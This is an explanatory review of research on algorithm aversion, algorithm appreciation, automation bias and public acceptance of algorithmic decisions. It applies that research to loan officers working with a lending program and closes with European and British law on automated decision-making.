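Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested how watching an algorithm make mistakes affects people's trust in it. In their first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores and essay quality to forecast the percentile at which real past students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

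The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and how far off those were. A third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

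The model's forecasts missed by an average of 22 percentiles, against 27 for the participants' own, and choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model was 3.0 among people with no practice and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own, larger errors had little effect on people's confidence in their own forecasts, which was 2.7 without practice and 2.5 after seeing the errors, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

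The same thing happened when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, and in a task where the model's advantage was much larger. In that task, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. They missed by about 8 places, and the model missed by about 4.

The largest of the five studies used this task with 1,036 people and shows that people can reject an algorithm even when they think it is more accurate than they are. People with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched it forecast expected 15. The true figure was 6, so watching made expectations more accurate, though they remained far too high. Participants still thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among those who thought so, 63 per cent of people who had not seen it forecast bet on it, compared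 with 55 per cent of people who had. An officer can therefore form a more accurate view of a program and make worse use of it, because the right choice depends on whether the program is more accurate than she is.

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later proposed an explanation that does not require people to have seen the algorithm fail. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* reports that they ran nine studies, published in 2020, and concluded that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. A slightly wrong forecast feels much worse than a perfect one, but a very bad forecast feels only a little worse than a bad one. People therefore prefer whichever method seems most likely to be almost exactly right, even if it does worse on average.

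Suppose an algorithm always misses by 8 points, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 20 the other half. The person's average error is 10, so the algorithm is better. But if displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the person seems better, because the algorithm causes an average displeasure of √8, or about 2.8, while the person causes an average of half of √20, or about 2.2.

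On this account, people will keep rejecting good algorithms wherever outcomes are partly random, because no algorithm can get close to perfect there. Loan repayment is partly random, since a healthy applicant with a steady job can fall ill the month after the lender grants the loan. Dietvorst and Bharti conclude that waiting for better technology won't solve the problem.

However, the theory does not fit all the earlier data. In the 2015 experiments, people in every group that answered the question thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. If they had simply chosen the method most likely to be perfect, they would have chosen the model. Loss of confidence after visible errors still seems to explain those results better. Diminishing sensitivity may explain why some people avoid an algorithm they have never seen at work.

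### Algorithm appreciation

Other experiments have found that people prefer an algorithm's advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and had them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight, but the researchers told some participants that it came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses.

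The researchers measured reliance by weight on advice, which is how far someone moves from their first guess towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guesses 183 pounds and then changes to 173 has moved halfway to 163, so the weight is 50 per cent.

| What people estimated | Weight on advice from people | Weight on the same advice from an algorithm |
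|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 30% | 45% |
| A song's place in the charts | 21% | 37% |
| How someone would rate a potential date | 26% | 38% |

The preference for algorithms held even for judgements about romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers predicted that participants would give more weight to advice from people.

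People's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. In the airline task, Logg and colleagues let participants choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, and 88 per cent chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but 66 per cent chose it over their own. Professional experience seemed to weaken the preference further. The researchers gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 national-security professionals, who make forecasts more often in their work. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who had received the algorithm's advice.

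Even people who prefer algorithms can rely on them too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice was an algorithm's average of 314 people's guesses and others that it was one randomly chosen person's guess. Participants given the average should have adopted it almost completely, because one more guess adds very little to 314, but they moved their own guesses only 34 per cent of the way towards it. Those given one person's guess should have moved halfway, and they moved 24 per cent of the way. Participants therefore relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but fell further short of the best response to it.

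### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates without looking for contrary evidence or giving it enough weight. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a program misses a forged payslip and the officer doesn't notice it either. A commission error is acting on a recommendation that other evidence shows to be wrong, as when the program marks a genuine payslip as forged and the officer refuses the loan without checking the payslip.

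Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the participants were 80 students, half of whom had the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their instruments did better. Aviation Today calls the difference in response rates large and treats it as a warning for the design of real cockpits, but students in a basic simulator are a weak guide to what trained pilots would do.

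Such aids can still be useful despite that result. *Automation*, which compares performance on the same events with and without an aid, found that the aid caused omission errors when it failed but modestly improved performance on the other events. Whether an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. Suppose people notice 90 per cent of problems unaided. With an aid, they notice 94 per cent of the problems it flags but only 60 per cent of those it misses. The aid is a net benefit as long as it misses fewer than about 12 per cent of problems. Above that rate, the 30-point loss on missed problems outweighs the 4-point gain on the rest.

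Gsenger and Strle list three causes of automation bias, taken from an earlier review: people save mental effort by following a simple rule, they believe the system analyses information better than they can, and they do less when they share work with a machine, as people often do in groups. Only the second is a form of trust. An officer who doubts a program's abilities may still let it do her checking because she is tired, or because she assumes someone else is responsible for catching its mistakes.

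Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" when it implies that misplaced trust is the cause. They studied alerting systems, including one in health care, and argue that several mechanisms can lead people to miss what the system misses. For example, a program that highlights suspicious entries may change where an officer looks, so that she misses a problem elsewhere on the page. Telling her to be more sceptical might not help, because she never decided to trust the program.

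### What reconciles the findings

These results look contradictory, but the experiments put people in very different positions.

| | Aversion | Appreciation | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw of the algorithm's errors | Each one, with its size | Nothing | Few errors, because the aid was very reliable |
| What they could use instead | Their own or another person's forecasts | Their own first guess | Their instruments, which took effort to check |
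| What they tended to do | Reject a better forecaster | Follow an algorithm more than people, but too little | Miss or accept the aid's mistakes |

Logg and colleagues point out that their results are consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model make forecasts either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. People became averse to the model after seeing it make mistakes. Participants in Logg and colleagues' main experiments on algorithm appreciation never saw the algorithm make mistakes, and most were comparing it with a stranger.

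Averages also hide large differences between people. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports preliminary findings that people were about equally divided when choosing between a person and an algorithm in a variety of settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not change their minds. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that its officers all misjudge its program in the same way, since some may well trust it too little and others too much.

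The visibility of errors could also give a single officer both problems. Because of the selective labels problem, she hears about recommended loans that defaulted but almost never about refused applicants who would have repaid. Going by the 2015 experiments, she will probably lose confidence in the program's recommendations to grant loans but keep her confidence in its recommendations to refuse them. Over time she would become stricter than the program, regardless of which kind of mistake it made more often.

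### Measuring calibration

An officer's stated trust in a program may not predict what she does. In one simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, yet in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced the engine's power to idle. In the forecasting experiments, most people who said they were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human. Questionnaires can help explain why an officer ignores a program, but they can't establish how much she relies on it.

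Behaviour is better evidence, but how often she follows the program is not enough by itself, since the officers who scored 68 and 92 both followed it 80 times. Two rates are needed to tell them apart. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she follows, and the underreliance rate is the share of right recommendations that she rejects. The officer who follows at random has rates of 80 and 20 per cent, and the most skilled officer has rates of 20 and 5 per cent. Weight on advice has the same limitation when all the advice is good, as it was in the weight-guessing experiment, because it measures how far people move towards the advice but not whether they would move less towards bad advice.

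An officer who follows a wrong recommendation might also have made the same mistake without it. To measure the recommendation's effect, a lender can record the officer's judgement before she sees the recommendation, as Logg and colleagues did, or compare her with officers who get no recommendation, as Skitka and colleagues did. The first method shows which answers she changed, but it may also affect how willing she is to change them. The second avoids that problem but needs more people.

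A reliable program makes overreliance hard to measure. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, 100 files contain only about five wrong recommendations, so a lender would need around 1,000 files to find 50. Even then, if an officer followed half of the wrong recommendations, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. A quicker method is to give officers past files with known outcomes, chosen to include plenty of the program's mistakes. The lender would have to keep this selection from the officers, because they would otherwise check more carefully than usual.

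### Admissions officers and other professionals

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on how experienced admissions officers used a score in their ordinary work, where they have more at stake than students in a laboratory and a professional judgement to defend. The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in 2022. Officers saw the score, from 1 to 10, beside each application. It predicted how likely the university was to admit the applicant.

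The researchers trained one model on one year of past decisions and another on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. If the officers relied heavily on the score, applicants would have done better when the officers saw the higher of their two scores.

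Showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores, though it would be expected to if officers were relying on them. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

That conclusion needs qualification because the university admitted so few people. Among applicants with two different scores, it admitted about 4.0 per cent of those whose lower score was shown and 4.4 per cent of those whose higher score was shown. The experiment rules out only effects larger than about one percentage point, and a one-point rise from 4 per cent would mean a quarter more admissions. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the effects that remain possible could still matter to an applicant.

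The result also does not show that the officers' trust was well calibrated. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the officers may have ignored the score, or used it while allowing for its imprecision. Both could be sensible. The models had learned to predict the university's own past decisions from the application, which the officers could read themselves, along with recommendation letters that were not given to the models. The officers may therefore have learned little from the score. And since there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit, nobody can calculate how often the officers followed a wrong score or rejected a right one.

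The circumstances probably mattered too, because the university presented the score as a rough guide for allocating attention and did not reject or advance any applicant because of it. A lender that asks its officers to justify every departure from a recommendation should not expect the same independence. Gsenger and Strle describe police officers who follow a prediction program's recommended patrol route to avoid having to explain why they did not.

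Wrong advice can do more damage in medicine, where the clinician is looking for a correct diagnosis. Radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when a decision-support system gave them wrong recommendations, and the less experienced seemed more likely to follow those recommendations. But experience doesn't always protect people, and more experienced pilots have sometimes been more prone to omission errors.

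Some professionals do distinguish good algorithmic advice from bad. Lee and colleagues cite a study of staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the details of the call. But Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. So the fact that people can override an algorithm does not show that they do so when they should.

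### Remedies for misplaced trust

A lender could display the program's confidence in each recommendation to help loan officers decide which ones to follow. A single accuracy figure, such as 80 per cent, doesn't distinguish between files. Suppose that half of the program's 100 recommendations come with 96 per cent confidence and half with 64 per cent, and that both figures are accurate. The program gets 48 right in the first group and 32 in the second, or 80 in total. An officer who follows the confident recommendations and judges the other 50 files herself gets 85 right overall if she is right about 37 of them, but only 78 if she is right about 30. She therefore needs to know how accurate she is on those files as well as how accurate the program is. The confidence figures must also be accurate, and those from neural networks are often too high. An officer who sees an inflated figure may rely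 on a wrong recommendation more than if she had seen no figure.

Explaining an algorithm's advice does not always help people judge when to trust it. Some evidence suggests that people adjust their reliance sensibly when they know how a system reached its advice, but Green's survey of human oversight cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Dietvorst and colleagues expected that transparency could either make people more comfortable with an algorithm or make it more obvious that the algorithm will err. An explanation is most likely to help if the officer can check it, as she can when the program reports that it could not match an employer's name. She can do little to check a list of forty weighted factors, which may only impress or confuse her.

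Asking officers to decide before they see the advice protects their independent judgement and gives the lender a record of how they would have decided alone. But it may also make them stick to their first answers, as the radiologists who classified knee scans seem to have done. Everyone in the weight-guessing experiment guessed before seeing the advice, and on average they moved less than halfway towards it, although it was almost exactly right. The procedure therefore suits offices where officers accept too many wrong recommendations, but could do harm where they reject too many right ones.

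Practice on known errors deals with automation bias more directly. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants training on automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because checking a specific recommendation is easier than checking everything for a problem the system has missed. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation had not flagged and to follow wrong recommendations.

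Varying a system's reliability over time reduces complacency much more than experience does. A lender could apply this by planting files with known errors at irregular intervals, so that officers often find something when they check. Officers who see many planted errors may conclude that the program is worse than it is, so the lender should tell them after each round which errors it planted and how accurate the program was on the genuine files.

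When loan officers reject a good program, letting them adjust its output may work better than trying to persuade them to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A lender could let officers raise or lower an applicant's estimated risk of default by up to 2 percentage points. The officers would have some control, but a bad adjustment would change the decision only for applicants near the cut-off. The limit would also prevent an officer from correcting a large mistake, so she would need a separate way to report one.

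Holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions has reduced automation bias, but making them justify only their disagreements with an algorithm encourages them to defer to it. A lender that wants written reasons for overrides could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the loan officer agreed.

Feedback is the most promising remedy for an officer who cannot tell good recommendations from bad, but the kind of feedback matters. In the 2015 experiments, people saw the result of every practice forecast and then made worse choices. They had to pick one forecaster for all the remaining cases, so they could use the results only to judge the model as a whole. An officer who can accept or reject each recommendation can make more use of feedback. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that people work better with AI when they find out which answers were right,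 though the evidence is far from conclusive.

To be useful, feedback has to distinguish between kinds of case. A lender might tell a loan officer that the program was right about 58 of the last 60 salaried applicants and 12 of the last 20 seasonal workers, while she was right about 55 of the salaried applicants and 17 of the seasonal workers. She would then know to follow the program for salaried applicants and rely on her own judgement for seasonal workers. On those 80 files, this would have given 75 right decisions, compared with 70 if she had always followed the program and 72 if she had always ignored it.

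## Whether people accept decisions made about them by algorithms

People may object to an algorithm's decisions about them for different reasons. Suppose a lender's program refuses an applicant a loan, and she says in a survey that the decision was unfair. She may think the program misjudged her. She may accept its estimate of her risk but resent that nobody heard her explain her debt. Or she may be angry about losing the loan, and would have been just as angry if a loan officer had refused her. The lender can address doubts about accuracy by publishing the program's error rates, and can offer an appeal to people who want a hearing, but changing who decides won't help if she objects to the refusal itself.

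### What people say they would delegate

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked Americans how they would divide 100 tasks between a person and AI. The four options were a person alone, a person with AI help, AI with a person's help, and AI alone. Lubars and Tan expected the answers to depend on motivation (how much someone values doing the task), difficulty, risk, and trust in the AI.

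The most common choice was a person with AI help, and no task had an average answer close to full automation. Trust was most strongly linked to willingness to delegate. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity, but risk and motivation had no clear effect. Only four or five people rated each task in each version of the survey, and they often disagreed, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one task.

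Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about AI agents, programs that can carry out a whole task such as booking a trip. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of it an agent should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while physical health averaged 1.95 and mental health 1.51. People chose to hand over the entire task in 15 per cent of answers and none of it in 16 per cent. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, went with about half a point more delegation. Privacy worries made no difference once the researchers allowed for the other answers.

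Everyone in this sample had used AI and 62 per cent had a positive view of it, so the general public is probably more reluctant. A much larger survey by Shao and colleagues, which Wheeler and colleagues cite, asked workers about their own jobs and covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought necessary.

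These surveys mostly treat people as users of AI. Someone who lets an agent book her flights can ask to approve the booking first, as many of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted to. She has no such control over the program a lender uses to decide on her loan application, so her willingness to delegate travel plans is weak evidence that she would accept the program's decision.

### Moral choices

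Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, proposed that one reason people object to algorithms is that they expect them to pick whatever produces the best measured outcome and ignore everything else, such as whether the choice breaks a promise. They predicted that people would object most when a choice could harm someone or limit their resources, freedoms or rights.

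In the first experiment, 707 people considered one of seven decisions that a health insurer makes. They rated how likely an employee and an algorithm were to decide by measurable outcomes alone, and they rated the algorithm 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. In the second, 706 people imagined that their insurer was about to give one of these decisions to an algorithm instead of an employee. The table shows their average answers on scales from 1 to 5.

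| The insurer's decision | Moral importance | Acceptability of considering only outcomes | Intention to switch insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to send advertisements | 2.26 | 3.43 | 1.81 |
| When to offer a renewal | 2.27 | 3.19 | 1.86 |
| Which agent to assign | 2.22 | 3.12 | 2.11 |
| What premium to charge | 3.02 | 3.05 | 2.57 |
| Which doctors to recommend | 2.87 | 2.84 | 2.68 |
| Who qualifies for a plan | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
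| Whether to cover a prescribed medicine | 3.63 | 2.48 | 3.38 |

Across the seven decisions, the correlation between moral importance and intention to switch was 0.93. Among individuals it was 0.42, so moral importance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in their intention to switch.

People might also have feared that an algorithm would make more mistakes about medicines than about advertisements. Participants in two further experiments, with 201 and 405 people, were therefore told that the person and the algorithm were equally accurate. They considered which of the two should choose which of two groups gets something, from shop coupons to rescue from a flood. In the smaller experiment, each extra point of moral importance that participants gave a choice went with a 0.23-point shift in preference towards the person on a seven-point scale, even among participants judging the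 same kind of choice.

A final experiment tested the explanation on human decision-makers. Participants also objected to employees trained to maximise outcomes, but still trusted the humans more than the algorithms, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the researchers' business school. The expected focus on outcomes therefore explains only part of the objection to algorithms.

This is awkward for a lender that hopes to gain acceptance by putting an officer in charge. If the officer applies the break-even rule to each file, she is making decisions the same way people dislike algorithms making them. A lender could instead build moral limits into the program, for example by preventing it from counting a period of illness against an applicant. Dietvorst and Bartels doubt that anyone could list all the relevant rules, because there are many and they often conflict.

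### A person, a program or both

Most real systems divide decisions between people and programs. In *Humans versus machines*, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) compared three arrangements in a survey of 3,930 people from a random sample of the German population. Each person read four short descriptions of decisions made by a bank, an employer, a prison and an employment agency. In some versions, a program decided. In others, an employee decided after the program made a recommendation or only supplied information.

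On average, people thought an algorithm's recommendation followed by a human decision was about as fair as a mainly human decision. They thought full automation was less fair, especially for hiring, dismissal and early release from prison. For the bank, they rated the version with a recommendation slightly fairer than the mainly human one. Decisions seemed less fair when they used information from the internet and, at least at work and at the employment agency, when they penalised people instead of helping them.

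Even the mainly human version involved a computer program, so the survey did not measure what people think of an officer who works without one. Respondents may have rated full automation low because they doubted its accuracy, since the descriptions gave no error rates. They also had no role in the story, so their answers are closer to a citizen's view of a policy than to an applicant's reaction. Asking whether each procedure was acceptable added little information, because the answers correlated with the fairness ratings at 0.91.

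Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology looked more closely at the human's part in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They first interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists, about a system Amsterdam had planned for detecting illegal lets. Most were open to using AI to screen reports from neighbours, but many wanted a civil servant involved. One said that even though owners might lie, an official should "give the owner a chance to at least defend and argue".

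The researchers then showed 223 people online one of several versions of such a system. In the automated versions, the program decided and a warning letter went out. In the others, the program flagged a property and a civil servant decided. People rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when a civil servant decided. Whether a civil servant was involved accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in ratings of the decision-maker's ability, 24 per cent for integrity and 18 per cent for benevolence. People doubted the city's goodwill in both cases, rating benevolence at an average of −0.49 with a civil servant and −1.68 without one, on a scale from −3 to 3.

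Two earlier experiments found no significant gain from adding a person to supervise a program, whether the person checked every decision or only the uncertain ones. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people value a human who decides with a program's advice more than one who supervises a program's decisions. On the ten-level scale of automation, that is roughly the difference between level 4, where the computer suggests, and level 6, where a person can veto. But the Delft experiment included only the advisory role, and its tasks and questions also differed from those of the earlier experiments. Varying the person's role within one scenario would be a fairer test.

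A higher fairness rating also does not show that the civil servant protects anyone, because participants judged a description in which she uses her own judgement and could not know whether she would catch the program's mistakes. In Michigan, 44 per cent of the fraud findings that involved staff were wrong.

### Separating errors, procedure and outcome

Researchers can separate the three complaints in a survey only if they vary or measure each one. Suppose 60 per cent of applicants refused by a program call the decision unfair, compared with 45 per cent of those refused by an officer. Then only 15 of the 60 percentage points depend on who decided. If the gap shrinks to 5 points once applicants learn that the program and the officer make the same number of mistakes, beliefs about errors explain about 10 of the 15 points, and the other 5 reflect a dislike of automated decisions themselves.

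Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, come closest to this second comparison. About 9,000 Americans saw pairs of imaginary decision-makers for bail or bank loans and chose one from each pair. Each profile gave the share of released defendants who committed crimes, or of borrowers who defaulted, and the shares of white and minority people wrongly jailed or refused loans. On average, respondents preferred a human to an algorithm with the same figures, though individuals varied widely. If respondents believed the figures, fear of errors cannot fully explain this preference.

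Other experiments vary whether the decision is favourable. *For Me or Against Me?* reports six in which people thought favourable decisions were fairer, whoever made them. When the decision went against them, they thought AI was fairer than a person because they saw it as unemotional, but this advantage shrank when the researchers drew attention to AI's biases. In the eleven studies in *Thumbs Up or Down*, people reacted less positively to being accepted by an algorithm than by a person, and the difference was smaller for rejections. This is apparently because people find it easier to take credit for an acceptance when a person grants it.

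If these results hold for loans, a lender that automates approvals and sends refusals to officers may be assigning its staff to the decisions where they improve applicants' reactions least. It could still have good reasons to do so, such as catching wrongful refusals.

People also judge a procedure by its results. *Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, found that people thought decisions were less biased when they turned out well, while the use of an algorithm made no overall difference. Such ratings may therefore partly reflect luck.

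| Study | Beliefs about errors | Who decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kern and colleagues | Not controlled | Varied | Help or penalty, but no result for the respondent |
| Dietvorst and Bartels, coupons to flood rescue | Described as equally accurate | Varied | Not varied |
| Bansak and Paulson | Error rates shown | Varied | Not varied for the respondent |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Measured as perceived ability | Varied | Not varied |
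| *For Me or Against Me?* | AI's biases highlighted | Varied | Varied |

The middle three studies can help distinguish doubts about accuracy from dislike of the procedure, and the last can distinguish the effect of the outcome from the effect of the decision-maker. Kern and colleagues' survey has the most representative sample but can make neither distinction.

Yurrita and colleagues also measured whether people agreed with the city's rules on holiday lets. People rated the decision-maker's integrity 0.25 points higher for each extra point of agreement. The effect is weak, but it means some complaints about an algorithm may really be about the policy it enforces.

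Giving reasons can improve a procedure without changing who makes the decision. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, report from experiments with 4,250 people that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. A lender can also give reasons for an automated refusal.

### Whether preferences should shape the standard

*Worse Than Human?* (2022) observes that few critics of algorithms have considered what consumers want. The case for considering this is strongest where people can't go elsewhere. A borrower can try another lender, but a benefit claimant has to deal with the state. If most citizens reject a way the state uses its power over them, officials need to justify it with more than a low error rate.

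Ignoring public opinion can also be impractical. In 2020 Californians voted against replacing cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, although cash bail had long been unpopular there. Bansak and Paulson note that opponents had spent about $10 million on a campaign that portrayed the algorithms as discriminatory. The vote shows that an arrangement can fail because the public doesn't accept it, however accurate it is, but it doesn't show that voters had compared the error rates.

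People who want to minimise harmful errors also need to consider preferences, because someone has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Bansak and Paulson's results show how the public might weigh them. Raising a lender's default rate by one percentage point made respondents 4.3 points less likely to choose it. Raising the rate of wrongful refusals by one point for both white and minority applicants made them about 6.2 points less likely to do so. An organisation that counted only its own losses would probably give wrongful refusals much less weight.

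The calculation can also include the value applicants place on a human decision. In the earlier example, where the program errs on 5 per cent of loans and the officer on 8 per cent, using the officer costs 180 more per application when an error costs 5,000. The officer would be worth the extra cost if applicants valued a human decision at 200 each on average, but not if they valued it at 50.

But this calculation adds up benefits and harms that fall on different people. Every applicant gets a human decision, while the extra mistakes seriously harm a few. A majority's mild preference for officers could outweigh the losses of the three in every hundred applicants whom officers misjudge and the program would have judged correctly.

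If each applicant could choose between the officer and the program, more of the risk would fall on the people who want to take it. But some might choose the officer for a bad reason. Yurrita and colleagues cite research that attributes the preference for humans partly to a belief that humans are easier to persuade. If they are, persuasive applicants would gain at the expense of the lender and its other customers, and the officer's decisions would become less consistent.

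Preferences can also be unjust. In the bail scenario, respondents gave little weight to equal treatment of racial groups as a separate goal. They valued closing a 20-percentage-point gap between the groups' rates of wrongful detention about as much as lowering both rates by 3 points. A standard based only on these preferences could allow a large racial disparity in return for a small general improvement. Protections against discrimination exist partly to stop majorities from making that trade.

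It makes sense to treat the three complaints differently. If people reject a program because they overestimate its errors, the organisation should publish the error rates and ask them again. If they dislike the result, the question is whether the rule is right. If they still dislike the procedure once they have accurate information, a standard should count that as a real drawback, but the organisation should check whether giving reasons or allowing an appeal would address it with fewer errors than giving the decision to a person. The arguments from dignity and legitimate authority for keeping some decisions with people don't depend on what anyone prefers, so surveys cannot settle them.

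### Evidence from people who have lived under such systems

Most of these findings come from people reacting to imaginary decisions. Even the property owners in the Delft interviews were judging a system that Amsterdam had not put into use. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* describes one exception, research on the grading of undergraduate essays. Students could not reliably tell whether a person or AI had graded their work, but their confidence in the grades fell noticeably when they learned that it was AI. This suggests that a survey taken before people know how a system works may give different results from one taken afterwards.

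Yurrita and colleagues recommend that cities interview people already affected by similar systems. These people can describe problems that a short scenario leaves out. A scenario about Michigan's fraud-detection system, for example, would probably have left out the questionnaires sent to accounts that claimants no longer checked.

Michigan also offers a rare chance to separate the three complaints, because the agency later established which fraud findings were wrong. Researchers could ask both the rightly and the wrongly accused how the state had treated them. If both groups complained that nobody had listened, errors alone could not explain that complaint. Researchers would also need to interview claimants whom the system had cleared, since people with a grievance are the most likely to volunteer.

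A lender could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning applications to an officer or a program, then surveying successful and refused applicants separately. If 50 per cent of refused applicants in one group and 60 per cent in the other called the decision fair, the lender would need answers from about 390 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. It could ask them again a year later to see whether their objections had faded, and record how many appealed or came back for another loan. It would also find out how many customers actually left, whereas people in Dietvorst and Bartels' experiment only said that they would switch insurers.

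## What current rules require people to decide

Legislators have written several explicit standards for dividing decisions, though each covers only some decisions. Most divide them by how much a person contributes to the decision, whether it involves discretion, or how much harm it could do. None of these tests compares how often the person and the algorithm are wrong, the comparison on which the break-even rule and triage are based.

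### The word "solely" in European law

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. It gives people the right not to face a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

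European regulators have issued guidance to stop organisations from avoiding the article by having a person rubber-stamp automated decisions, the loophole that Green criticises. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. According to a guide to common myths about automated decisions on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, a reviewer who never departs from a system's recommendations may be evidence of rubber-stamping.

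That inference requires a long record of decisions. Suppose a program is wrong on 5 per cent of files, and a careful officer corrects half of its errors and never overrides a correct result. She disagrees with it on 2.5 per cent of files, so the chance that she agrees with it 20 times in a row is about 60 per cent, but the chance that she agrees 200 times in a row is less than 1 per cent.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the GDPR's article on automated decisions to credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA would not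 have to explain the score, and the lender would not know enough to explain it.

The court did not define how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the score to count as a decision. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. A score is therefore probably a decision if it leads a lender to refuse 97 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, but it may not be if officers read the files and refuse only 60.

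The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would let a company treat a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warned in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that companies might justify automation by designing a service that depends on it. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group that opposes much of the package.

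The change has not become law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed it in its first draft, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026, and the summary in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no change to automated decisions. The European Parliament should settle its own position in February, according to netzpolitik.org's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The two institutions must then negotiate, and the original Article 22 applies until they agree.

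The EU's AI Act will add a separate duty for high-risk systems, which include those used to decide on dismissals. People must be able to understand, override and switch off these systems. Slosser, Aasa and Olsen pointed out in *Trustworthy AI* (2023) that the draft act did not explain when a person should override a system. The EU has since postponed the main duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026).

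Britain has relaxed its version of the GDPR. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances, unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

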